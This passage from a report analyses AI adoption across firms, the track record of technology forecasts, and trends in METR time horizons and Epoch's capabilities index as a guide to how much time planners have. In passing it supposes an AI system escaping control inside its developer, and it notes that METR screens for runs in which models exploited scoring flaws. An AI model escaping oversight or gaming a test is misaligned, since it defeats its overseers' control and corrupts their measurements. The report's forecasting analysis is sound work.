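Firms show the same pattern. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of the firms using AI applied it in three or fewer business functions, and that two-thirds used it only to assist with tasks, not to take them over. Only 2% reported that AI had reduced employment. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey in which 86% of small businesses used AI and 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. The respondents had all been through a Goldman Sachs training programme,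 so the 86% is weak evidence about small businesses in general, but even in this keen group, most of those using AI had not fully integrated it.

Using AI agents comes closer to reorganising work, because a firm has to hand them whole tasks. In August 2026 McKinsey reported that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, meaning they had moved beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%, according to Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026*, which compiles the McKinsey results. Only 37% of all respondents reported any positive effect of AI on operating profit. The gap between large and smaller organisations fits Griliches's account of corn. If agents have to be adapted to each firm's data and procedures, suppliers will first serve the firms whose contracts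 pay most, and small firms will wait for a product that suits them.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, a much higher share than the Census Bureau finds. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

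Different crises begin at different stages of adoption. A school that sets essays as homework has trouble as soon as its pupils use chatbots, whatever firms are doing. Confidential documents can start leaking into chatbots when staff use these tools without permission. Large-scale job losses mostly can't happen until firms reorganise, because a firm that has changed nothing still needs the same people.

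### The argument that society has decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which were transformative but worked through existing institutions over a long period. They distinguish four stages: inventing better AI methods, building useful products, first adopting those products, and spreading them through the economy. Methods can improve very fast without speeding up the later stages much, because a technology can spread only as fast as people, organisations and institutions change. They therefore expect the economic effects to take decades.

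Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is partly about safety. Where mistakes can do serious harm, organisations can't rely on a system just because it does well on tests. They give the example of Epic, a health-records company that sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in the company's own checks, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Hospitals learn about such failures only by using a product, and each failure gives regulators and managers a reason to move carefully. The other part of the argument is the one David made about factories. Firms have to discover how to organise work around AI, and they learn much of this by trying things that fail.

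Narayanan and Kapoor had also seen the early surveys, but did not accept that AI was spreading faster than the PC had. A PC cost thousands of dollars, while a chatbot is free to try, so trying one shows much less commitment than buying a PC did. The surveys implied that AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, so Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI might well be spreading more slowly than the PC had, if measured by hours of use.

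The share of workers using AI has since grown so fast that the comparison with the PC is no longer very reassuring, but their objection still has force when adoption is measured by working hours. The version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* published in 2026 estimates that AI assisted between 1% and 7% of working hours in late 2024. The upper figure is twice the earlier one, but the range is very wide and there is no matching figure for PCs in 1984, so nobody can say which technology was ahead by that measure.

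The slow view fits the evidence on reorganised work better. Four years after ChatGPT's launch, most firms that use AI use it for only a few purposes, and most executives report no effect. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by only 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years. However, four years of data can't confirm a forecast that spans decades. A sudden jump in productivity would have been strong evidence against the slow view, but according to the J-curve, firms in the middle of a rapid reorganisation wouldn't show one either.

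### The argument that the gap is shorter this time

Electricity, which needed new wiring, took more than 30 years to get from American cities to farm households. The PC, which was expensive, took about 20 years to reach most American homes. AI runs on phones, computers and connections that people already have, and users only have to type or speak. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that this is why AI has spread so quickly. Anthropic sells the AI model Claude and has an interest in showing rapid adoption, but the survey figures for individual use support the claim that AI has spread quickly.

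In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that professionals, including doctors and lawyers, were already using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to work out how. This is a good answer to the claim that caution in risky fields will hold back all use, but a weaker answer to the claim about factories, because doctors can consult chatbots without reorganising their hospitals.

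The more serious problem for the view that AI will spread slowly is that AI keeps gaining abilities after people adopt it. Suppliers replace the model behind a chatbot, so subscribers get new abilities through the same subscription, whereas a motor that a factory owner bought in 1905 gained none after it was installed. Much of the delay with earlier technologies came from getting equipment to users, and hundreds of millions of AI users are already past that stage.

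Appel and colleagues have some evidence of how quickly existing users respond. After Anthropic gave Claude the ability to search the web in March 2025, the share of conversations about searching electronic sources rose from 0.03% to 0.49% by August. Over the eight months to August, the share in which users handed over a complete task, with little back and forth, rose from 27% to 39%. Anthropic used a newer model to classify the later conversations, which may have inflated the rise, though it also found a significant increase with the older model. Claude's users may also be keener on AI than most people. But the changes took only months, and no institution had to approve them.

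AI might also speed up the reorganisation. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with observing that skilled workers have usually worked out how to apply new technologies, and that AI could take over part of that role. If a firm could ask an agent to clean up its records and redesign its procedures, David's bottleneck would ease. So far there is little sign of this outside the largest companies. If agents made it easy for firms to adopt agents, the figure for McKinsey's smaller organisations would probably have risen, but it stayed flat at 22%.

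Appel and colleagues also found in their data that models do complex tasks well only if they have the right information, which in many firms sits in old systems or in employees' heads. They suggest that some firms will have to make costly investments in their data and organisation before they can use AI this way. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, even though it comes from a company that would benefit from faster adoption. Formal adoption can still be fast. According to Human Progress's *Organizational AI Adoption Increases Significantly*, Gallup found that the share of American employees who said their organisation had integrated AI tools rose from 41% to 47% in a single quarter of 2026.

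The evidence supports the fast view on access and the slow view on reorganisation, at least up to 2026. It is much less clear whether reorganisation will stay slow, because agents that can carry out long tasks on their own are recent, and most surveys of their economic effects cover years when firms hardly had them.

### How much time the gap adds

For a crisis that depends on reorganised work, such as widespread job losses, the gap adds years to the lead time. The PC allows a rough estimate of how many. American productivity growth picked up about 14 years after the IBM PC was released. If firms reorganise around AI at the same pace, the equivalent date is late 2036. But generative AI reached 37% of workers almost three times as fast as computers did, and if reorganisation speeds up as much as individual use has, the date is late 2027. Counted from November 2026, that leaves between one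 and ten years. A measure that takes 24 months to prepare would be about a year late for the earlier date, but ready well before the later one.

Neither date is a forecast, because both rest on a single precedent and use productivity as a stand-in for the disruption that planners care about. Change also comes sooner in some jobs than the average suggests, and entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI may be affected years before the national figures move. Programmers, for instance, already work with tools that suit AI well, while a care home has few tasks it could hand over to AI. A government could use the order in which industries adopt AI to decide whom to help first, even if it can't predict when AI will affect the whole economy.

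When harm comes from individual use, the delay between release and adoption adds months at most to the time available to prepare. Schools had almost no time between ChatGPT's release and the first essays written with it, and they would have even less if a chatbot that pupils already use gained a new feature.

A few users are enough to cause some crises. If 100 million people can use a program that copies voices and one in a million of them wants to rob a bank, there are 100 potential robbers. If adoption were ten times slower, there would still be ten, and a single competent gang may be enough to make the bank's voice check useless. The same is true of cyber-attacks and of help with biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an attacker needs much more than a model, and that defenders can block attacks at other points, as email filters do with fraudulent messages. This is a reason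 to think defence can work, but not that attacks will come later. For these crises, lead time runs out around when the wrong people get access to the capability. If an AI system escapes control inside the company that developed it, the crisis can come before the system has any outside users.

Slow diffusion can make such crises worse. Attackers are individuals or small groups who can take up a new tool in a day, while the defenders are banks, hospitals and government departments, which have to buy, test and install their protection through the same slow procedures that delay their other uses of AI. The delays that give policymakers more time to prepare for changes in the labour market therefore also make security preparations take longer.

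## How well past technology forecasts have done

If a crisis can begin once a few people have a new capability, planners need to know when that capability will exist. People have published such forecasts for decades, and researchers have checked some of the older ones. The share they judged correct ranges from 14% to 76%, largely because they used different criteria.

### Whether the technology arrived

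In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how eight experts rated those forecasts on a five-point scale. About 45% of the forecasts received an average rating of at least "Okay", the second-highest grade. The experts gave some of their best ratings to satellite broadcasts to homes and the widespread use of computers in business, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

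Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the forecasts. They may not have meant this as a success rate, but they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations with chances of up to about 83%, so they presumably rated the main hundred higher. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

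The 45% figure is rough because the experts differed greatly on how many forecasts had come true. One forecast, for new techniques for keeping physically fit, was also so broad that almost any new exercise trend would fulfill it. Nobody polled other informed people in 1967, so we cannot tell whether Kahn and Wiener knew more than their contemporaries.

About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with less than half of those in other fields. Albright attributes this to computing and communications equipment already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow. The economist John Kay makes the related point that anyone projecting past progress forward from 1966 would have greatly overestimated the change in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics.

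Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reported a much higher score. They took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from the work of five forecasters in the 1990s. Ten senior US Army scientists rated the statements they felt qualified to judge, on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Statements about sensing, command and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection.

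This scoring was fairly lenient. A statement earned full credit if a system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use anywhere in the world, and a partly correct statement earned partial credit. Kott and Perconti also left out statements too vague to assess and removed qualifiers, turning "may" into "will", so their score can't be used to judge whether the original forecasters were overconfident. They worked at the Army's research laboratory, which has an interest in showing that long-range forecasts are useful. They acknowledge that they did not count technologies that arrived without being forecast, which would matter to a planner trying to avoid surprises at least as much as false alarms.

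### Whether it arrived on time

Albright, like Kott and Perconti, tested whether a technology had arrived by a deadline. Under this test, a 1996 forecast that an army would have a new kind of shell by 2020 would count as correct whether the shell appeared in 1998 or 2019, but the difference would matter a lot to a planner who needed to know the date.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also scored the date. A forecast succeeded only if the event came within a set margin of the predicted date, equal to 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. The shell forecast looked 24 years ahead, so the shell would have to appear between late 2012 and early 2027. If it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full credit, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a miss. Under their rule, 38% to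 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, even though the longer ones had wider margins.

Fye and colleagues compared nine attributes of the forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were the most accurate about dates. This suggests asking experts which events to prepare for and using trends to estimate their dates. But the two methods were used on different questions, so the experts may have predicted easier events. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so a planner can't improve them by adding a few years to every date.

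The forecasts came from a project for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the project first checked 310 forecasts. For a larger round in 2012, its analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 of them specific enough to assess and checked 1,055 against later evidence. Few documents record inventions that never appeared, so the unchecked half may contain more failures than the checked half.

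Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined all three reviews for a grant-making foundation and found it difficult to learn much from them, because forecasters had rarely stated how confident they were and often had no reason to expect that anyone would check their forecasts. He commissioned Mullins (2018) to assess at least 400 more forecasts in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, but found those results hard to learn from as well. Many of the forecasts were too vague. For example, one forecast from 1964 was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. This came true in 1997 if beating the world chess champion is enough, but was more than twenty years late if the machine also has to hold a conversation.

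### How errors grow when forecasters extend a trend

Forecasting a number, such as the price of a solar panel, avoids most of the problems with wording. It also allows a *hindcast*, in which researchers give a method only the data available at some past date and compare its forecast with what followed. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran thousands of hindcasts on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. Their starting point was a general form of Moore's law, in which the cost of a technology falls by roughly the same percentage each year. They wrote it as a *random walk with drift*:

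*y*(*t* + 1) = *y*(*t*) + *μ* + *n*

Here *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost, *μ* is the average yearly change (the drift) and *n* is a random shock with variance *K*². The shocks are permanent. If a shortage raises the cost this year, next year's change starts from that higher cost, and the cost does not tend to return to its old path.

The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last *m* yearly changes and extends it *h* years ahead. New shocks then add up, contributing *hK*² to the expected squared error. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, because the past changes contained shocks too. That mistake has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and repeating it for *h* years multiplies the variance by *h*². Together, the two give

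mean squared error = *K*² × (*h* + *h*²/*m*)

Suppose a product costs $100 today, and its price behaves like that of solar panels in the data, with *μ* = −0.10 (a fall of about 10% a year) and *K* = 0.15. The forecaster has data on six yearly price changes.

| | Two years ahead | Six years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| New shocks, *h* | 2 | 6 |
| Mistake in the drift, *h*²/*m* | 0.67 | 6 |
| Total, in multiples of *K*² | 2.67 | 12 |
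| Forecast price | $82 | $55 |
| Range for about two-thirds of outcomes | $64 to $105 | $33 to $92 |

The squared error is 4.5 times as large at six years as at two, so the typical error, its square root, is about 2.1 times as large. Error in the estimated drift accounts for a quarter of the squared error at two years and half at six.

In practice the ranges should be wider. A forecaster who estimates *K* from the same six changes must multiply the squared error by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), or 5/3. Farmer and Lafond also found squared errors about twice as large as this version of the formula predicts, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Doubling the squared error alone would widen the six-year range to between $26 and $114, so the price might not fall at all. When they allowed for these runs, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well at horizons of up to 20 years.

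Dividing the typical error by the yearly progress gives a rough estimate of the error in the date. The table's typical six-year error of 0.52 is about five years of progress for solar panels. For transistors, whose cost fell about five times as fast with only a little more noise, the same calculation gives less than two years. A faster trend can give more precise dates, but only if it isn't proportionally noisier. Across the 53 technologies, faster progress usually came with almost proportionally more noise.

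An AI metric that began in 2020 has six yearly changes by 2026, so this example applies to it. Testing more models within those six years would improve the estimate of the noise but barely improve the estimate of the drift, which depends only on the first and last readings. A better estimate of the drift requires a longer record. Farmer and Lafond's errors shrank as they used more years of data, but even perfect knowledge of the drift would only reduce the six-year total from 12 to 6. A planner could reasonably use a short AI trend to time a preparation that takes two years, but if it takes six, the forecast date is too uncertain to wait for.

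The hindcasts probably make forecasting look somewhat easier than it is, because they leave out technologies that a forecaster working at the time would not have known to drop. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive.

Moore's law predicts costs from the passage of time alone. The main alternative is Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. Béla Nagy and colleagues compared these and other laws in 2013, using nearly the same data as Farmer and Lafond. They found that Wright's law produced the best forecasts, with Moore's "not far behind", as quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). Farmer and Lafond describe the result as roughly a tie. In a later test, *How well do experience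 curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Wright's law again did slightly better, and the two laws' forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

The two laws agree so closely because total production often grows at a steady rate, and cost then falls steadily over time under either law. They differ when production suddenly speeds up or slows down. Wright's law accounts for the change, but a forecaster who uses it to predict a date also has to predict production.

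### Solar panels and driverless cars

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' forecasts with those from models based on these two laws. They checked forecasts made in various past years for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. The models' central estimates were closer, and their ranges captured the actual costs better. In forecasts for 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, even though experts' past forecasts had been less accurate. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, note that earlier reviews also found that actual values fell outside experts' ranges too often.

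However, both the experts and the models underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector, which models fitted to earlier years could not account for. The researchers caution in CMCC's press release, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, that they studied one period and a group of related technologies. If the six forecasts missed for the same reason, they are weaker evidence than six independent misses would be.

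Solar power is the best-known example of a technology that advanced faster than forecast. By Farmer and Lafond's figures, the inflation-adjusted price of a watt of solar capacity fell by a factor of more than 2,000 between 1956 and 2013. Yet the International Energy Agency, whose outlooks many governments use for planning, projected for years that annual solar installations would level off, and had to raise its projections as installations kept growing. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, 2022) was still urging energy modellers to allow for a high probability of cheap renewables. Social pressure may partly explain this caution. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk being laughed at if they predict an 80% fall in cost over ten years, even though solar has already had one.

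Experts are sometimes too optimistic about energy. Farmer and Lafond point out that, for several decades, American forecasts of the cost of nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

Forecasts for driverless cars were too optimistic. Many of those made between 2014 and 2018 gave dates around 2020. In 2019 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year, but there were none. In October 2020 Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a taxi service without drivers to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona. So a forecast of "driverless cars by 2020" was right only if it meant that a company would run some, rather than that most people could use one.

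New Space Economy recommends forecasting each stage of a technology's progress separately, which would have prevented much of this confusion. Forecasters also need to check how their predictions turned out. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about driverless cars and AI on 1 January 2018, and in *Predictions Scorecard* (Brooks, 2019) he began checking them every year against the unedited originals.

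### Which lessons apply to AI

All three reviews found that forecasts about computing or information technology did better than others, which is mildly encouraging for AI. If Albright is right, they did well because they followed long, steady trends. A forecast that computing will keep getting cheaper follows such a trend, but a forecast that AI will be able to run a company by a certain year also requires judging how much computing, or what else, the task needs.

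Farmer and Lafond's formula has a similar limit. It applies to costs in fixed units, such as dollars per watt, and they had trouble even with televisions because the quality of a set had changed so much. AI has no agreed unit of ability. A forecaster can extend a trend in test scores, but the formula leaves out the separate uncertainty about what score is needed to disrupt a bank or a hospital. It should still be a useful guide to how errors grow with the forecast horizon, though if anything the real errors will be larger.

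Solar power shows that forecasts based on past trends can be too slow once governments and investors start putting much more money into a technology. AI has also attracted enormous investment, so forecasts based on its earlier trends could be too slow as well. But Gambhir (2021) lists several things that can stop costs from falling, including material shortages and physical limits, and shortages of chips or electricity could have the same effect on AI. The solar record is a reason to take early dates seriously, but it doesn't justify making every forecast earlier.

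The missed forecasts for driverless cars are most relevant where AI has to be reliable before anyone can use it, as in hospitals. A car that drives safely 99% of the time is far too dangerous to sell, and fixing the last 1% can take many years. But a criminal who uses AI to copy voices can fail with 99 banks and still profit from the hundredth, so misuse won't necessarily arrive later than forecast.

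## Extrapolating measured trends in AI capability

Forecasters who extrapolate trends in AI ability most often measure it by the time a skilled person would need to do the same work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced this measure in 2025. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. By METR's figures, the 50% time horizon of the best systems rose from about 50 minutes in early 2025 to about a working week in autumn 2026.

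### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes a person about nine minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes about eight hours. Each task comes with all the information needed to do it, and a computer scores the result.

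METR hired professionals to do most of the tasks and timed their attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions as the AI. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. METR then runs each AI model six times on every task and checks for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring.

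The last step is to fit a logistic curve to each model's results. This is the same shape as the adoption curve, but it falls as tasks get longer, and the logarithm of task length takes the place of time. If *t* is the human time for a task and *H* is the model's 50% horizon, the chance of success is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*)

The constant *b* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as *t* increases. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is 50%. Setting *P* to 80% gives (*t*/*H*)^*b* = 1/4, so the 80% horizon is *H* divided by 4^(1/*b*). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which makes *b* about 0.86.

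On that curve, a system with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of eight hours. It would succeed 95% of the time on tasks of about 80 minutes and 99% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes. The last two figures are guesses from the shape of the curve, because METR has too few very short tasks to measure such high reliability. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon also varies between models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

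The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar. He argues that reliability has been the main problem with generative AI, and that a chart of 50% success doesn't measure it. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects the same at higher reliability levels. If so, requiring more reliability delays when horizons reach a given length but doesn't change how fast they grow. The 80% horizon reaches any given length log₂(5) ≈ 2.3 doublings after the 50% horizon does.

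A time horizon measures the length of tasks an AI system can complete by how long those tasks take people. It is often misread as the time the system can work unsupervised, but AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks as a group, but its chance of success varies from task to task. When GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, it always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

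### From seven months to under four

Kwa and colleagues plotted the 50% horizons of 13 leading models against their release dates and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Extending this trend, they calculated that the horizon would pass a working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

The estimated rate depends on where the line starts and which tasks are in the test. METR (2026) revised the test in January 2026, increasing the number of tasks to 228, and compared the results:

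| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 2019 figures agree partly because METR reused its earlier results for the oldest models. Changing the tasks had a large effect on the estimates for newer models, lowering the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raising the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR also had actual human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and used estimates for the rest.

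By early 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks, so few remained that could show the limits of their ability. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at 12 hours, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from five hours to 66. He concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

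METR responded in November with a test that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This makes it more likely that the acceleration was real, since the longer tasks were meant to fix the problem Lee described.

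Results were weaker on work that needed judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated the test designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and now rates those of the newest models as borderline. But Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to check. The 3.6-month figure is therefore mainly evidence about work whose results a computer can check.

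### Forecasts made from the trend

The original trend, a doubling every seven months from 50 minutes in February 2025, would have given a horizon of about five hours by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. METR's figure of a working week, or 40 hours, is eight times as long. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed in between, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

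A year earlier, some people had made the opposite mistake and expected progress to be faster than it was. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours. He estimated that horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, faster than before but without a large jump.

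In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon any AI model would have at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she set her median at 24 hours in case growth had sped up, and gave a 20% chance that the horizon would exceed 40 hours. In March she called her software forecasts "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By September, with nearly four months of the year left, the best model had a horizon of about 40 hours.

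Cotra knew the data well (she now works at METR) and had allowed for acceleration, but within two months her forecast proved too low. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts suggest why such forecasts are hard, since a trend that began in 2024 gives forecasters fewer than three years of data to estimate its rate from. The rate may also change again. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

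### A second measure, and the problem of scale

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, publishes the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. A single benchmark is little use once the best models score close to 100%. By comparing models that were given overlapping sets of tests, Epoch can put old, easy benchmarks and new, hard ones on the same scale.

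The leading score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam's rule of thumb, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, is that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, Epoch's 14 points a year implies a doubling every 4.3 months, and OpenAI's 16.4 implies one every 3.7 months. Both are close to METR's figure of 3.6 months.

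This agreement is some evidence that the fast trend is not a quirk of METR's tasks. It does not independently confirm the trend, because the five-point rule comes from models on METR's own chart and both measures rely mostly on problems whose answers a computer can check.

A more basic objection is that ability has no true scale. Going from one hour to two is not inherently the same gain in ability as going from 20 hours to 40, and an ECI point has no meaning outside the index. The same series of models can show steady growth in ECI points, exponential growth in hours and slowing growth in the percentage of questions answered on an old test. Anyone who claims that AI progress is accelerating therefore has to specify the scale.

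The objection is weaker when applied to dates. If someone relabels 40 hours as ten points and 167 hours as twelve, the threshold is relabeled too, so a given forecast still crosses it on the same day. But the scale influences which forecast people make, because they tend to extend whatever looks like a straight line. A straight line in hours through the values for February 2025 and September 2026 would reach 167 hours in 2031, while a straight line in the logarithm of hours, which is exponential growth, would reach it in 2027.

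The best way to choose between these curves is to see which has fitted past data. METR reports that an exponential fitted the time horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects an S-curve for now, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and the ceiling would be a guess, as it is with early adoption data. So an exponential is a reasonable choice for the next few doublings, but the data cannot show when exponential growth will stop.

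### Dating a working month and a working year

If growth stays exponential, the date of a threshold is

date = release date of the best model + *D* × log₂(*threshold* / *H*)

where *D* is the doubling time and *H* is the current horizon. With *H* at 40 hours in September 2026, a working month of 167 hours is log₂(4.2) = 2.1 doublings away. A working year of 2,000 hours is 5.6 doublings away. The two columns below use METR's newest doubling time and the one from its 2025 paper.

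| 50% horizon reaches | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | May 2028 | December 2029 |

With a threshold of one working month, the slow rate puts the date seven months later than the fast one. Raising the threshold to a year delays the date by 13 months at the fast rate and 25 at the slow one. The date therefore depends more on which threshold matters than on which of these rates is right. More testing could narrow down the rate, but a planner still wouldn't know whether a company can replace a team of programmers once AI handles month-long tasks, or only once it handles year-long ones.

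If users need 80% success, every date in the table comes another 2.3 doublings later, which is eight months at the fast rate and 16 at the slow one. The starting value is also uncertain. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from five hours to 66, or about 3.6 doublings, which is as large as the gap between a working month and a working year. METR's longer tasks should have reduced this kind of error, but "about a working week" is still a rough estimate.

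Because growth is exponential, even a large error in the measured level of capability shifts a forecast by a limited amount of time. Kwa and colleagues noted that even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, in under a decade AI agents would still be able to do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or about a year at the newest rate. Most planners would find an error in the rate harder to handle, because its effect grows the further ahead they look.

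### Whether abilities arrive smoothly or suddenly

A smooth trend in the average could still hide sudden jumps in particular abilities, a possibility researchers argued about in the early 2020s. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) described abilities that were absent in smaller models and appeared in larger ones, often abruptly. In arithmetic, for example, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size and then improved steeply. If dangerous abilities arrived this way, nobody could forecast them from the performance of smaller models.

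In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the jumps often came from the scoring. Suppose a test gives credit only when all five digits of an answer are right. A model that gets each digit right 60% of the time scores 0.6⁵, or 8%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. Steady improvement on each digit therefore produces a jump in the test score. When the researchers gave partial credit, many of the jumps turned into smooth curves.

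Forecasters can watch the smoother score, but everyone else still faces the jump. If a cyber-attack takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 8% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 61%. A bank under attack would experience that as a sudden change, even if the underlying skill had improved smoothly. Real attackers can often recover from mistakes, which softens the effect.

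Evidence from office work points to gradual change. Murray's *How will AI automation hit* reports on a study by the research group MIT FutureTech. The researchers had AI models do more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government database of occupations, and collected over 60,000 ratings from people who do such work. Between spring 2024 and summer 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from 60% to over 70%. A response counted as a success if it was at least minimally sufficient without edits.

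Task length made surprisingly little difference to success, which fell by only six or seven percentage points when tasks were ten times longer. On METR's curve, success falls from 50% at the 50% horizon to 12% on tasks ten times longer. FutureTech describes the pattern as a rising tide, in which AI improves at nearly everything at once, rather than a wave that suddenly engulfs one group of tasks.

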